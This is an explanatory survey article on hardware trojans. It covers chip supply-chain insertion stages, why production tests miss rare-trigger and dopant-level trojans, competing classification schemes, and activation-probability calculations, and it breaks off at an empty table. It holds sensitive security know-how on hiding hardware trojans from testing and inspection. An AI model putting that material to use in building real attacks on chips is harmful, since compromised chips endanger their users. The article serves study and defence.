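# Hardware Trojans Classified by Trigger, Payload and Insertion Phase

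## What a hardware trojan is and how a chip is made

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden and harmful change to a chip's circuit. It may add a few components to a design that has millions, remove some, or alter existing wires and transistors. A trojan can leak a secret key, corrupt a calculation or shut the device down. Trojans are a concern because many companies are involved in making a chip. One company designs it using ready-made blocks bought from others, another turns the design into a physical layout, and a factory, possibly on another continent, manufactures it. According to *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study for Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), attackers can insert trojans at almost all stages of development and production.

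Researchers classify trojans by what triggers them, what they do, and the stage at which they enter the chip. Understanding these categories requires a few terms from digital circuits.

### Gates, nets and a trojan of two gates

A digital chip computes with two values, 0 and 1, represented by two voltage levels. A net is a wire inside the chip that carries one of these values. A gate takes the values on one or more nets and puts a result on another. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Gates have no memory, so their outputs follow their inputs after a tiny delay. A flip-flop stores a single bit and takes in a new one only when the chip's clock ticks. The time between two consecutive ticks is a clock cycle. During a cycle, the gates work out new values from the stored bits and the chip's inputs, and at the next tick the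 flip-flops store the results.

An attacker can add a trojan to a finished design by connecting two new gates to three of its nets, T1, T2 and P. The first is an AND gate with T1 and T2 as its inputs. The second is a XOR gate inserted into a cut in P, with the AND gate's output as its other input. The XOR gate passes P unchanged when the AND gate outputs 0 and flips it when the AND gate outputs 1. The chip therefore works as designed unless T1 and T2 are both 1, in which case the gates that P feeds receive the opposite value. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) uses a trojan with this behaviour as its generic example.

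The AND gate is the trigger, the part of a trojan that determines when it activates. The XOR gate is the payload, the part that does the harm (people also use the word for the harm itself). The trigger does no damage, but it helps an attacker by keeping the trojan dormant. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of trojans in sensors, describes the ideal trigger condition as one that normal operation almost never meets, such as one particular 1,024-bit input. A condition that depends on only two nets is met far more often, unless both nets rarely carry a 1.

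An attacker can change the trigger or the payload and keep the other. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives an example that keeps the AND trigger but uses a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several signals, as the payload. When the trigger fires, the multiplexer sends secret data to an output of the chip. Saravanan and colleagues also show a trojan with a different trigger, in which T1 and T2 drive a counter and P changes only after the count finishes. The AND gate is a combinational trigger because it depends only on values present at the same moment. The counter is a sequential trigger because it needs flip-flops or other memory to keep track of earlier events. Some trojans have no trigger and are active from the moment the chip powers up.

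### Faults, bugs, firmware and backdoors

If an engineer finds a chip in which P sometimes has the wrong value, a trojan is a possible cause but usually not the most likely one. A speck of dust may have joined two wires during fabrication, which is a manufacturing fault and occurs at a random place in some copies of the chip. Or the designers may have made a mistake in the logic, which is a bug and appears in every copy. Neither is a trojan, because nobody intended it. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) make intention part of their definition of a trojan and treat an unintended change as equivalent to a random fault.

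The circuits themselves could be identical in each case, which makes it difficult to build a test. As Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." Engineers can list the ways a wire tends to break, but they have no such list of what an attacker might think of.

An unintentional flaw can still be serious. In *Trustworthy Electronics*, Heyszl, Sigl and colleagues (2022) class Spectre and Meltdown as unintentional vulnerabilities, although these two attacks on processors bypassed the isolation between programs.

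Malicious firmware is, in principle, easier to distinguish from a hardware trojan. Firmware is software that a manufacturer stores permanently in a device, and an attacker who alters it does not change the circuit. Gebali (2024) notes in lecture slides that software support can remove a software trojan in the field, but nobody can remove a hardware trojan from a fabricated chip. The term "hardware trojan" is sometimes used more broadly. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) from the US standards institute NIST, lists firmware and circuit boards among the places where hardware trojans might sit, but limits its own analysis to circuits inside the chip. According to a summary by the chip company Rambus, the guidance on custom chips that the US National Security Agency issued in August 2026 leaves out firmware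 and software.

Authors differ most on whether a backdoor that the maker installed on purpose counts as a hardware trojan. Heyszl and colleagues use "backdoor" for everything intentional and treat hardware trojans as one kind. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, define a trojan as a change made without the knowledge of the company that designs the chip, which excludes a backdoor that the company builds for itself. Sisejkovic and colleagues come to nearly the same conclusion because they assume that the owner of the design is trusted.

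The narrower meaning works better for sorting trojans by the stage at which they enter, because it uses one party's intended design as the reference for identifying where the chip departed from it. The distinction may matter little to a customer with a compromised chip. A rogue employee still counts as an attacker under the narrower meaning, because the employer does not know about the trojan.

Actual cases can be hard to classify because a designer's motive can't be determined from the circuit. Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods found a hidden way into an FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures after purchase. According to New Electronics' *Trojans aren't restricted to the software domain*, they recovered the key to it from side-channel emissions and could then reach the encryption keys stored in the chip. The magazine adds that such entry points are usually debugging aids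 meant to stay secret. Heyszl and colleagues consider it unclear whether this one was a backdoor or an undocumented debugging interface. Either could lead to serious attacks.

### From specification to finished device

Rekhi and colleagues note that there is no standard set of stages for a chip's life, and they use eight. The National Security Agency uses a finer division. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists a threat catalogue for custom chips, dated 25 August 2026, which sorts possible compromises into 18 categories, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. The order of events is much the same in every scheme. The hand-overs below come mainly from Sisejkovic and colleagues, with the two-gate trojan shown in each form of the design.

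| Stage | Who holds the design | Form of the design | The two-gate trojan in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Owner of the design | Text document | A harmful requirement, with no gates yet |
| RTL design | Owner | Code | One extra condition |
| Bought-in blocks | Vendor, then owner | Code, gate list or layout | Part of a block the owner did not write |
| Synthesis | Owner or outside design house | List of gates (netlist) | Two extra entries |
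| Layout | Owner or outside design house | File of shapes | A few extra shapes and wires |
| Masks and fabrication | Foundry | File, then masks, then silicon | A handful of transistors |
| Testing | Foundry or test company | Chips and test patterns | The same transistors |
| Packaging and assembly | Foundry or assembly firm | Packaged chips, then devices | The same, under a cover |
| Distribution | Equipment makers, sellers, users | Finished devices | The same, inside a product |

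The specification states what the chip should do and sets goals for its speed, power use and area. Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or VHDL, which describes registers (groups of flip-flops) and the signals between them. RTL reads like a program, except that the parts it describes all work at once. Some firms write in a more abstract language such as C and use a tool to generate the RTL.

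Companies seldom write a chip's whole design themselves. They buy third-party IP, ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and connect these to their own code. A soft block arrives as RTL, a firm block as a netlist and a hard block as a finished layout. A buyer can read a soft block, but Shakya and colleagues observe that most blocks come in hard or encrypted form, which leaves the buyer with a black box.

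Synthesis is the step in which software translates RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the nets that join them. The software picks the gates from a technology library, which must match a process the chosen foundry offers. It also simplifies the design, so the netlist doesn't match the code line by line. Fraunhofer AISEC studied this for the German security office and warned that such optimisations can compromise circuits that designers added to protect against physical attacks. A netlist can therefore differ from what its designers intended even without an attacker.

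Placement and routing turn the netlist, which has no geometry, into a physical layout. Software gives every gate a position and every net a path, and lays out the clock tree, the branching wires that carry the clock signal to each part of the chip on time. It then saves the layout in the GDSII file format. An outside design house often does this work, and it may be the first third party with full access to the design. Most design houses also add circuitry that makes the chip easier to test.

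HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how the foundry uses the layout file to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon. From this point on, the owner cannot check the product by reading a file, and somebody has to measure the chip, photograph it or take it apart.

Shakya and colleagues analysed a 10-gigabit Ethernet controller, a modest circuit by current standards, and counted 102,669 nets and 102,047 components, including 21,830 flip-flops. Two extra gates would increase the number of components by about 0.002 per cent.

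After fabrication, the chip goes through testing and packaging, which adds its protective cover and pins. Rekhi and colleagues add a provisioning step, in which a company loads data such as secret keys into the chip. Assembly firms then build the chip into a device, which passes through equipment makers and sellers to its users.

### What production tests look for

A production test is designed only to find chips with fabrication defects. The tester applies test patterns, which are sets of input values, and compares the chip's outputs with those expected from a defect-free chip. Trying every pattern is impractical. A circuit with 64 input bits and no memory has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

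Engineers therefore use software to choose the patterns, and the software works from a short list of known fault types. Shakya and colleagues name four. In a stuck-at fault, a net stays fixed at 0 or at 1. In a bridging fault, two nets that should be separate are connected. In a transition delay fault, one net changes value too slowly, and in a path delay fault, the total delay along a chain of gates is too long.

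To test whether T1 is stuck at 0, the software looks for a pattern that would set T1 to 1 in a sound chip and would make the fault change an output. If the chip then gives the wrong output, the tester rejects it. The software does the same for T1 stuck at 1, then for T2, and so on through the netlist. Nets deep inside a chip are hard to reach from the pins, so designers add scan chains. In test mode, a scan chain links the flip-flops into one long row so that the tester can shift in any values, pulse the clock, and shift the results out.

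Suppose someone at the foundry adds the two-gate trojan. The software prepared its test patterns from the owner's netlist, which has no AND gate between T1 and T2. One pattern checks T1 and another checks T2, but no pattern has to set both to 1 at once. With two ordinary nets, a pattern would probably do so by accident, P would come out wrong, and the chip would fail its test. If both nets are seldom 1, this is unlikely, and Saravanan and colleagues note that production patterns may never activate such a trojan. The foundry may also know the patterns in advance, since, as Jain and colleagues point out, it often runs the production tests itself.

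A good test score is weak evidence that a chip has no added logic. Shakya and colleagues found no untestable faults in the Ethernet controller, but they counted 494 nets from which a trojan could take its inputs and remain very difficult to detect.

If the trojan was inserted earlier, say in the RTL, the software treats the AND and XOR gates as part of the intended circuit and tries to test them like any others. It may well find a pattern that sets T1 and T2 to 1. But it calculates the expected output from the same netlist, so that output includes the flipped P. The chip produces the expected output and passes, which shows only that the foundry built the circuit, including the trojan, to match the netlist.

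Testers could target combinations of nets instead of single nets. The Ethernet controller has about 5.3 billion pairs of nets, and a trigger can use more than two. That figure overstates the work, because one test pattern covers a great many pairs at once, but rare combinations are hard to cover. Researchers have written software to target them, but Jain and colleagues judge that large designs give an attacker too many possible triggers for the software to cover well.

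The other approach is to measure the chip's side channels, the information that escapes through power use, timing, heat or radio emission. The XOR gate delays P slightly even while the trojan is inactive, and both gates draw a little current. But chips without trojans also vary. Shakya and colleagues warn that these variations can lead to false alarms and missed trojans, and that most side-channel methods need a chip or model known to be clean for comparison.

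Inspectors can also look for a sequential trigger's flip-flops, which are not in the chip's scan chain because they were not part of the original design. Jain and colleagues describe how Stern and colleagues searched for them by shining an infrared laser through the back of a chip. They made one image while the chip ran normally and another while a known pattern moved through the scan chain. Any flip-flop that was active in the first image but not in the second was suspect. This method can expose a counter but not the two-gate trojan, which has no flip-flops.

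## The published classification schemes and where they disagree

Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic published the first detailed classification of hardware trojans in 2008. Researchers at the time had no common set of trojans for testing detection methods, and most teams built their own. As Shakya and colleagues complain, a trojan that suits one method may not suit another, so nobody could compare the results. A shared list of classes would at least let a team say which kinds of trojan it had used to test its method.

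Tehranipoor and Koushanfar explain the 2008 scheme's three headings in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*: physical, activation and action. The physical heading covers the trojan's type, its size, its distribution across the chip, and whether the attacker had to redo the layout to fit it in. By type, a trojan is functional if it adds or removes transistors or gates, and parametric if it modifies existing wires and logic. Activation is either internal or external, where external means that the trojan responds to the outside world through an antenna or sensor. Under action, a trojan can modify the chip's function, modify its specification (its delay, for example) or transmit information to the attacker.

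The early schemes have no category for the phase in which a trojan is inserted. *Systematic Analysis and Methodologies for Hardware Security*, Moein's 2015 doctoral thesis, notes that these schemes assumed attackers would strike only during fabrication.

### Five attributes, then six

In 2010, Rajendran, Karri and colleagues reorganised the scheme around five attributes: insertion phase, abstraction level, activation mechanism, effect and location. *Hardware Trojans* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2011), a literature review for Australia's defence research organisation, presents it alongside two older schemes. The five-attribute scheme dropped physical characteristics, but Shakya and colleagues restored them as a sixth attribute when they built a collection of test circuits containing trojans. The *Trojan Taxonomy* on Trust-Hub, the website that distributes those circuits, has the following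 values.

| Attribute | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | When the trojan enters | Specification; design; fabrication; testing; assembly and package |
| Abstraction level | The form of the design that the attacker alters | System; development environment; register-transfer; gate; layout; physical |
| Activation mechanism | What makes it act | Always on; triggered internally (time-based or physical-condition-based); triggered externally (user input or component output) |
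| Effect | What it does | Change the functionality; degrade performance; leak information; denial of service |
| Location | Which part of the system it sits in | Processor; memory; I/O (inputs and outputs); power supply; clock grid |
| Physical characteristics | What the altered circuit looks like | Distribution; size; type (parametric or functional); structure (layout same or layout changed) |

Insertion phase and abstraction level are easy to confuse. An attacker in the design phase could alter the RTL, the netlist or the layout, so the phase doesn't determine the level. "Development environment" refers to the design software, through which an attacker can insert a trojan into a circuit without changing the engineers' code.

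Some of Trust-Hub's phases only loosely describe insertion. For the testing phase, it explains that an adversary may manipulate the tests to hide a trojan already in the chip, which doesn't insert one. Its example for assembly is an unshielded wire between sound chips, which is a real weakness in a circuit board but doesn't change a chip. Trust-Hub has no entry for distribution, although Tehranipoor and Koushanfar mention an attacker who swaps genuine chips for altered ones in transit, which they count as part of fabrication.

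Researchers also disagree about which phases an attacker can use. Chakraborty, Narasimhan and Bhunia regarded specification, package testing and deployment as safe, according to Beaumont and colleagues, who reply that an untrusted party could influence any stage, for instance by retrofitting a trojan in the supply chain. Sisejkovic and colleagues trust the owner and leave flaws in the specification out of their study. A better list of phases would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about whom to trust.

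Trust-Hub defines a trojan's size as the number of transistors or gates added or removed, so a trojan made by thinning one wire has a size of zero. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar also count components that the attacker has compromised, which gives the same trojan a nonzero size.

### Schemes built on other distinctions

A second family of schemes classifies Trojans by trigger and payload. Beaumont and colleagues trace it to Wolff and colleagues in 2008, and say Chakraborty, Narasimhan and Bhunia extended it in 2010. Each part can be digital or analog, and an analog part works with a continuous quantity such as voltage or temperature. Digital triggers are either combinational or sequential. A digital payload changes the value on a net or in memory, and an analog payload changes the chip's delay or power use. Information leaks and denial of service belong to a third group of payloads, called "other".

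*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* calls this digital and analog scheme "the standard taxonomy", which overstates its standing. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe it as one of four schemes and call only the six-attribute scheme "comprehensive".

Moein tried to combine the existing schemes into one, with eight categories containing 33 attributes. Only two of those attributes, internal and external triggering, also appear in all four earlier schemes that the thesis compares with Moein's. Just one of the four includes insertion phases.

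The thesis also arranges the attributes in a 33-by-33 grid, where a 1 in row *i* and column *j* means that attribute *i* can lead to attribute *j*. For example, the row for specification has a 1 in the column for design because a faulty specification can produce a faulty design, and design leads to fabrication in the same way. The sum of a column is the number of attributes that can lead to that attribute, and the sum of a row is the number that it can lead to. An investigator who knows only some of a suspected trojan's attributes could follow the 1s to see what the others might be.

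Recent papers mostly use only the distinctions they need. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which uses language models to find trojans in RTL code, sorts them into four types by effect alone. Saravanan and colleagues divide trojans into combinational and sequential types. *SenTrojan* describes the usual division as between logic-based trojans, which add gates, and dopant-based trojans, which alter physical properties of the silicon. These closely match the functional and parametric types of 2008.

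Saravanan and colleagues also find that existing assessment techniques do not adequately model trojans hidden inside standard cells, the ready-made layouts from which tools assemble gates. These trojans are also hard to classify by abstraction level, since the netlist may still list the expected gates while one of them misbehaves internally.

Other schemes start from the attacker. Xue and colleagues (2020) organise their survey by seven attack scenarios, and Shakya and colleagues list seven combinations of trusted and untrusted companies.

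Sisejkovic and colleagues criticise the descriptive schemes most sharply, arguing that they pile up features without helping a defender decide what to do about any class. They favour classifying trojans only by whether the attacker has to reverse-engineer the design, that is, work out what its parts do. A class-1 trojan requires this for its trigger, its payload or both. Their example is a change to a processor's instruction decoder that halts the processor when a particular sequence of instructions appears, because the attacker has to find the decoder first. An attacker can insert a class-2 trojan without this knowledge, for example by putting an XOR gate on a randomly chosen wire in any design, though the result might do little damage, be easy to detect or never activate.

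The division is useful in practice because making a design harder to understand may deter a class-1 attack, while a class-2 attacker can ignore it. But the class depends on what the attacker knew, which may not be evident from the circuit. The two-gate trojan on nets T1, T2 and P belongs to class 2 if the attacker picked the three nets at random, but the same gates belong to class 1 if the attacker studied the design and chose P because it controls access to a secret key.

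### Always-on trojans and temperature sensors

The 2008 scheme treats always-on as a kind of internal activation. Trust-Hub gives it a separate branch and groups internal and external triggers on the other. Moein and Beaumont and colleagues put always-on, internal and external at the same level. The digital and analog scheme has no place for an always-on trojan, because it is based on the assumption that every trojan has a trigger.

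Much of the disagreement is about how to arrange the categories, but the schemes also differ on whether a trojan that makes a chip wear out early has a trigger. Suppose an attacker at the foundry weakens some transistors so that they fail after a year. Beaumont and colleagues classify such trojans as always-on, meaning they have no trigger, while conceding that the gradual wear acts as a subtle trigger. In the digital and analog scheme, as Sisejkovic and colleagues describe it, device ageing is an analog trigger.

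The schemes also disagree on whether temperature is an internal or external trigger. The 2008 tree lists sensors under both external and internal activation. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe internal activation by sensors for temperature, humidity and altitude. Beaumont and colleagues cite them for nearly the same list but put it under external triggers, though they also mention monitoring the chip's temperature under internal triggers. Trust-Hub classifies temperature as internal.

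"Internal" can describe where the trojan detects the trigger condition or where the condition arises. The same temperature sensor responds to heat from a busy processor, which arises inside the chip, and to heat from an attacker's hot-air gun, which comes from outside. Classifying triggers by where the condition arises is more useful to a defender, because the origin determines who can set the trojan off. *SenTrojan* describes a case that is even harder to classify, in which a physical signal from outside activates a trojan in an analog sensor and the attacker needs no access to software or digital circuits. Trust-Hub's external branch offers only user input and component output, and neither describes this case well.

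### Changed functions, denied service and stolen privileges

A chip that stops working no longer does what its designers intended, so any trojan that causes denial of service also changes the chip's functionality. The 2008 scheme lists "disable" under modified function, while Trust-Hub puts denial of service in a separate class. Shakya and colleagues do both in one paper. Their text gives denial of service as an example of changed functionality, but their diagram makes it a class of its own. Recent papers also differ. *TrojanLoC* has a separate type for denial of service, while *CITADEL* (2026), a paper on generating trojans with language models, lists only altered functionality, leaked information and degraded reliability. Counts of denial-of-service trojans therefore can't be compared directly across schemes.

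Denial of service also overlaps with degraded performance. Moein lists faster battery depletion under reduced reliability, but defines denial of service to include using up the device's power or slowing its computation. Beaumont and colleagues put battery drain under denial of service. They also put early wear-out there, whereas Trust-Hub's definition of degraded performance includes reduced reliability. A reasonable rule would be to reserve denial of service for trojans that make a function unavailable and degraded performance for those that make it work worse. Even then, a trojan that slowly wears out a chip would move from degraded performance to denial of service.

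The schemes disagree partly because some classes describe a mechanism and others a harm. Thinning a wire modifies the chip's specification in the 2008 sense. If the signal on that wire then arrives after the clock tick, a flip-flop stores the wrong bit and the chip's function has also changed, so both descriptions are correct. The digital and analog scheme mixes the two kinds of class in one list, since its first two payload groups describe how a payload works and "other" mostly describes what the victim loses.

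The schemes also define "functional" differently. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar call a trojan functional if it adds or removes components. Moein calls a trojan functional if it changes what the device does, and parametric if it exploits properties such as power use. An added circuit built only to waste power is therefore functional under the first definition but appears parametric under the second.

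Privilege escalation has no class in any of these schemes, although it may be among the most damaging things a trojan can do. It gives an ordinary program or user access to memory and operations that a processor normally reserves for the operating system. King and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 with the Illinois Malicious Processor. According to Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, King's group modified the code of Leon, an open-source processor, and ran the result on an FPGA board. One change let an attacker bypass memory protection, and another let the processor run hidden firmware. Together the changes added less than 1 per cent to the logic, with a timing overhead of about 12 per cent.

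King and colleagues built three attacks on this hardware. The first gave an intruder full control of the system without checking credentials, the second allowed a login without a password, and the third stole passwords and sent them to the attacker. Beaumont and colleagues report that the login attack took only 1,341 gates. They discuss all three attacks under modified functionality, although the third is clearly also an information leak. Because the attacker can supply new firmware, the circuit does not determine the effect, so anyone classifying it has to decide whether to go by the effects shown so far or those it makes possible. Classifying it under "changed functionality" also puts it in the same category as a trojan that occasionally gets an addition wrong.

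### A2 under six schemes

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trojan that is a good test of the schemes because it combines an analog trigger with a digital payload. The trigger uses a capacitor, which stores a little charge from a nearby wire when the wire switches between 0 and 1. After enough switching, the stored charge forces a flip-flop to a value the attacker wants. The flip-flop's bit records whether the current program has the operating system's privileges, so an attacker who can run a program that makes the wire switch often enough can take over the machine. *Malicious Hardware*, a page from Rice SIMS, a lab involved in the work, reports that the trojan worked in manufactured copies of the OR1200, a complete processor.

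The table classifies A2 under six of the schemes. Where a scheme's definitions left room for doubt, the entry follows the most natural reading.

| Scheme | Entry for A2 | Lost from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2008 | Functional, small, layout same; internal and conditional activation; modifies function | Insertion phase, analog trigger, gain in privilege |
| Digital and analog | Analog trigger; digital payload on a circuit node | Insertion phase, location, gain in privilege |
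| Trust-Hub | Fabrication; layout level; triggered; changes functionality; processor; functional, small, layout same | Analog trigger, gain in privilege |
| Moein | Fabrication; transistor level; sequential; internally triggered; changes functionality; processor; functional, small | Analog trigger, gain in privilege |
| *TrojanLoC* | Functionality modification | Everything except the broad effect |
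| Reverse-engineering classes | Class 1 | Trigger, location and effect |

The Trust-Hub entry classifies A2 only as "triggered" because none of the four kinds of trigger clearly applies. Its capacitor takes time to charge but is not a timer. The capacitor's voltage is a physical condition, but a program controls it, and that program is something like user input. Chakraborty, Narasimhan and Bhunia had already proposed a trigger with a slowly charging capacitor in 2010. Beaumont and colleagues discuss that proposal among sequential triggers, since the charge records past activity. The scheme that divides triggers into digital and analog would make it analog, however, and "sequential" is a subdivision of digital. As *SenTrojan* points out, A2 still monitors digital states inside the chip, so neither label is wrong.

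A defender probably needs the insertion phase most from the table, since checking the RTL cannot reveal a trojan that enters at the foundry. Only the Trust-Hub and Moein entries include the phase. The digital and analog entry is better for someone designing a test, who needs to know that the trigger is not a counter made of flip-flops. The class-1 label points to a possible defence, making the privilege bit hard to find in the layout. None of the entries shows that the attacker gains control of the whole machine.

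A practical record would use the six attributes and add two plain-language remarks, one on how the trigger works and one on what the attacker gains. This would be less tidy than a new classification tree but preserve more information.

### Cases to test and the likelihood of an attack

A taxonomy is useful as a checklist. Trust-Hub's first five attributes cover five insertion phases, six abstraction levels, five kinds of activation, four effects and five locations, which gives 3,000 combinations before counting physical characteristics. Many are impossible or nearly so, such as a change to RTL code during packaging. When the five-attribute scheme appeared in 2010, the 56 trojans used to check it covered only 17 combinations, and its designers listed 12 more that nobody had yet reported. One was a trojan added during assembly, activated by another component, that leaks data through the chip's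 inputs and outputs. A tester working only from known examples could easily have missed it.

A test that included trojans from every class would still be incomplete, because a single class can contain an enormous number of different circuits. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider et al., 2016), which defines trojan classes formally, calls the public benchmarks "just the tip of the iceberg".

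The number of examples in a class is a poor measure of how likely that kind of attack is. At a 2008 student contest in New York, teams had a month to hide trojans in an encryption device built on an FPGA. Beaumont and colleagues report that 90 per cent of the entries were inserted at the design phase, 50 per cent responded to user input and 75 per cent were in the input and output units. But the organisers had given the teams the device's source code, so the design phase was the obvious place to work. The figures would presumably have been different if the teams had received finished layouts instead.

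Moein's grid has the same limit, since a 1 means that one attribute can lead to another, not that it often does. To estimate a probability, someone would need to know who has access to a design, what they want, what the attack would cost them and how often such attacks have happened, which is especially hard to establish. In 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world trojan, and they doubted that a company that found one in its chips would announce it.

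## Always-on trojans and triggers that wait for rare values

Multiplying a few probabilities gives an estimate of how often a trojan with a combinational trigger would act once it is in a chip. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate. An always-on trojan has no trigger, so this calculation doesn't apply, and the attacker has to hide the trojan in some other way.

### Trojans without a trigger

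An always-on trojan that corrupted every calculation would fail the first production test. Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning*, conclude that the payload must have non-functional effects to stay hidden. The chip's outputs remain correct while something else changes, such as its power use or temperature. For example, a trojan can leak an encryption key through a side channel, such as small variations in the chip's current, while the chip still encrypts data correctly. A test that checks only the outputs would miss the leak.

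In 2008, Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic described another possibility, in which the attacker weakens wires or transistors that the chip seldom uses. Suppose a clock cycle lasts 1 nanosecond and a signal takes 0.8 nanoseconds to pass through a certain chain of gates. If someone at the foundry slows the chain to 1.1 nanoseconds, a change that has to travel its whole length arrives too late, and the flip-flop at the end stores the old value. The weakness is present from power-up, but it causes errors only when the data sends a change through the whole chain.

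In *A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans*, Ghandali, Becker and colleagues (2016) built a trojan on this principle that an attacker can set off at will. They slowed gates along one rarely used path in a simulated 32-bit multiplier, without adding any gates. In simulations, 260 million random inputs produced no late signal, but a pair of consecutive inputs that their software had computed in advance produced one. They call this a triggered trojan, but an inspector might well call it always-on because it has no trigger circuit.

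*Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2014) describes trojans that are also hard to classify. They activate with a probability of 0.001 when the supply voltage falls by 20 per cent. An attacker who lowers the voltage therefore controls the odds of a fault but not its exact timing.

Trojans can also hide in circuits that are in constant use. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) put an always-on trojan into a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Chip makers add impurities called dopants to silicon to give each part of a transistor the right electrical behaviour. Becker and colleagues changed the type of dopant in a few transistors, which holds the output of the affected gates constant without changing the wiring.

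The generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting an internal state. Fixing part of that state leaves only 2ⁿ possible outputs, where the attacker chooses n. If n were 32, an attacker would have about 4.3 billion numbers to try instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each number still looks random because encryption scrambles its input. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed NIST's tests for randomness.

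### Exercise, power and the 2008 argument

Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic argued that a parametric always-on trojan is visible only if a test exercises the part that the attacker weakened. They also argued that a triggered trojan draws some power even while dormant, because its added gates are connected to the rest of the chip. If they were right, a tester would need well-chosen input patterns for the parametric trojan and could look for the triggered one with a sensitive enough power measurement.

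The claim about parametric trojans needs qualifying, because exercising a trojan isn't always enough to expose it, or always necessary. Becker and colleagues' generator exercises its trojan constantly and still passes its tests. Ordinary optical inspection usually misses a change of dopant, but Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, found that images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring above them, can reveal it without running the chip. This takes at most 16 times as many images as a metal layer does. The 2008 argument works better for a slowed path, because measuring the delay requires sending a signal along it.

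A trojan can use power without firing, because its nets still change value. Shakya and colleagues simulated a 12-gate trojan in the Ethernet controller, with a trigger that compares 16 nets with a fixed pattern. The trigger never fired in 5,218 random input patterns, but nets inside the trojan changed value 4,229 times because parts of the comparison sometimes matched. The whole circuit made 106,664,486 changes, about 25,000 times as many. In three other places in the controller, the same trojan made between 3,598 and 13,484 changes.

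Becker and colleagues write that side-channel methods can typically detect trojans only down to roughly a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design's size. The 12-gate trojan has about 1/8,500 as many gates as the controller, which is just within that limit, but its share of the activity is well below it.

Two other trojans that Shakya and colleagues tested, b19-T100 and s38584-T200, made no changes, although each has 83 gates. This doesn't quite refute the 2008 claim, because a transistor leaks a little current even when nothing switches. But the claim is little help to a tester who can't measure so small a difference. Saravanan and colleagues report that trojans in ten cells of an encryption circuit with 160,756 gates raised its power use by 0.02 per cent, which normal variation between clean chips could easily hide.

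### The probability that a trigger fires

Take a trigger that fires when n nets all carry their rare values in the same clock cycle. Let p₁ be the fraction of cycles in which the first net has its rare value, p₂ the fraction for the second, and so on. If the second net's value has nothing to do with the first's, it will be rare in a fraction p₂ of the cycles in which the first is rare. Both are then rare in p₁ × p₂ of all cycles. Repeating the step for each further net gives the activation probability:

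P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product shrinks quickly. In a 2008 example from Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic, ten nets with a probability of 0.001 each give P = 0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker generally takes trigger inputs from nets that seldom switch.

Trust-Hub's EthernetMAC10GE-T710 is a version of the Ethernet controller with a trojan triggered by a specific 16-bit pattern. According to Shakya and colleagues, the trigger's probability is 6.43 × 10⁻²³. If the 16 nets were independent and each took its required value half the time, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. The sixteenth root of 6.43 × 10⁻²³ is 0.041, so the nets take their required values a geometric average of about 4 per cent of the time.

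Four per cent is not especially rare, since an AND gate with four random inputs outputs a 1 in 6.25 per cent of cycles, and one with five does so in about 3.1 per cent. The trigger's probability is tiny because it uses so many nets. A trigger using three nets with a probability of 0.0001 each would have a probability of 10⁻¹², which is more than ten billion times as high.

A trigger can also fire without anyone noticing. As *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* explains, detection depends on the payload reaching an observable output as well as on the trigger. Suppose that the two-gate trojan flips net P, and that P feeds an AND gate whose other input happens to be 0. The AND gate outputs 0 either way, and the error goes no further. If q is the fraction of firings in which the effect reaches an output, the probability of a visible error in a given cycle is:

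P(visible) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × q

The value of q must come from cycles in which the trigger fires, because the rare values that fire it may also block or open the payload's path to the output.

In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues measured how often effects get lost. They sampled possible four-net trojans in several small test circuits, discarded those that could never fire, and applied 100,000 random patterns. In c2670, 92.56 per cent of the triggers fired at least once, but only 30.32 per cent of the trojans caused an error that a tester could observe. In c6288, a multiplier in which almost every net feeds into the result, the figures were 99.91 and 97.81 per cent. These percentages suggest that q varies a great deal between circuits, though they are not values of q, because a trojan counted as detected even if only one of its firings caused an observable error.

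A low q also limits the attacker, because a payload meant to corrupt results does no harm if its effect never leaves the circuit.

### Probability as waiting time

If a trigger has probability P of firing in each clock cycle, independently of other cycles, the average wait on a chip running at f cycles per second is 1/(P × f) seconds. The table gives this wait for several triggers at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles per second. RS232-T1700 and RS232-T1200 are Trust-Hub trojans in a serial-port circuit, and their trigger probabilities come from Shakya and colleagues.

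| Trigger | Probability per cycle | Average wait at 1.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
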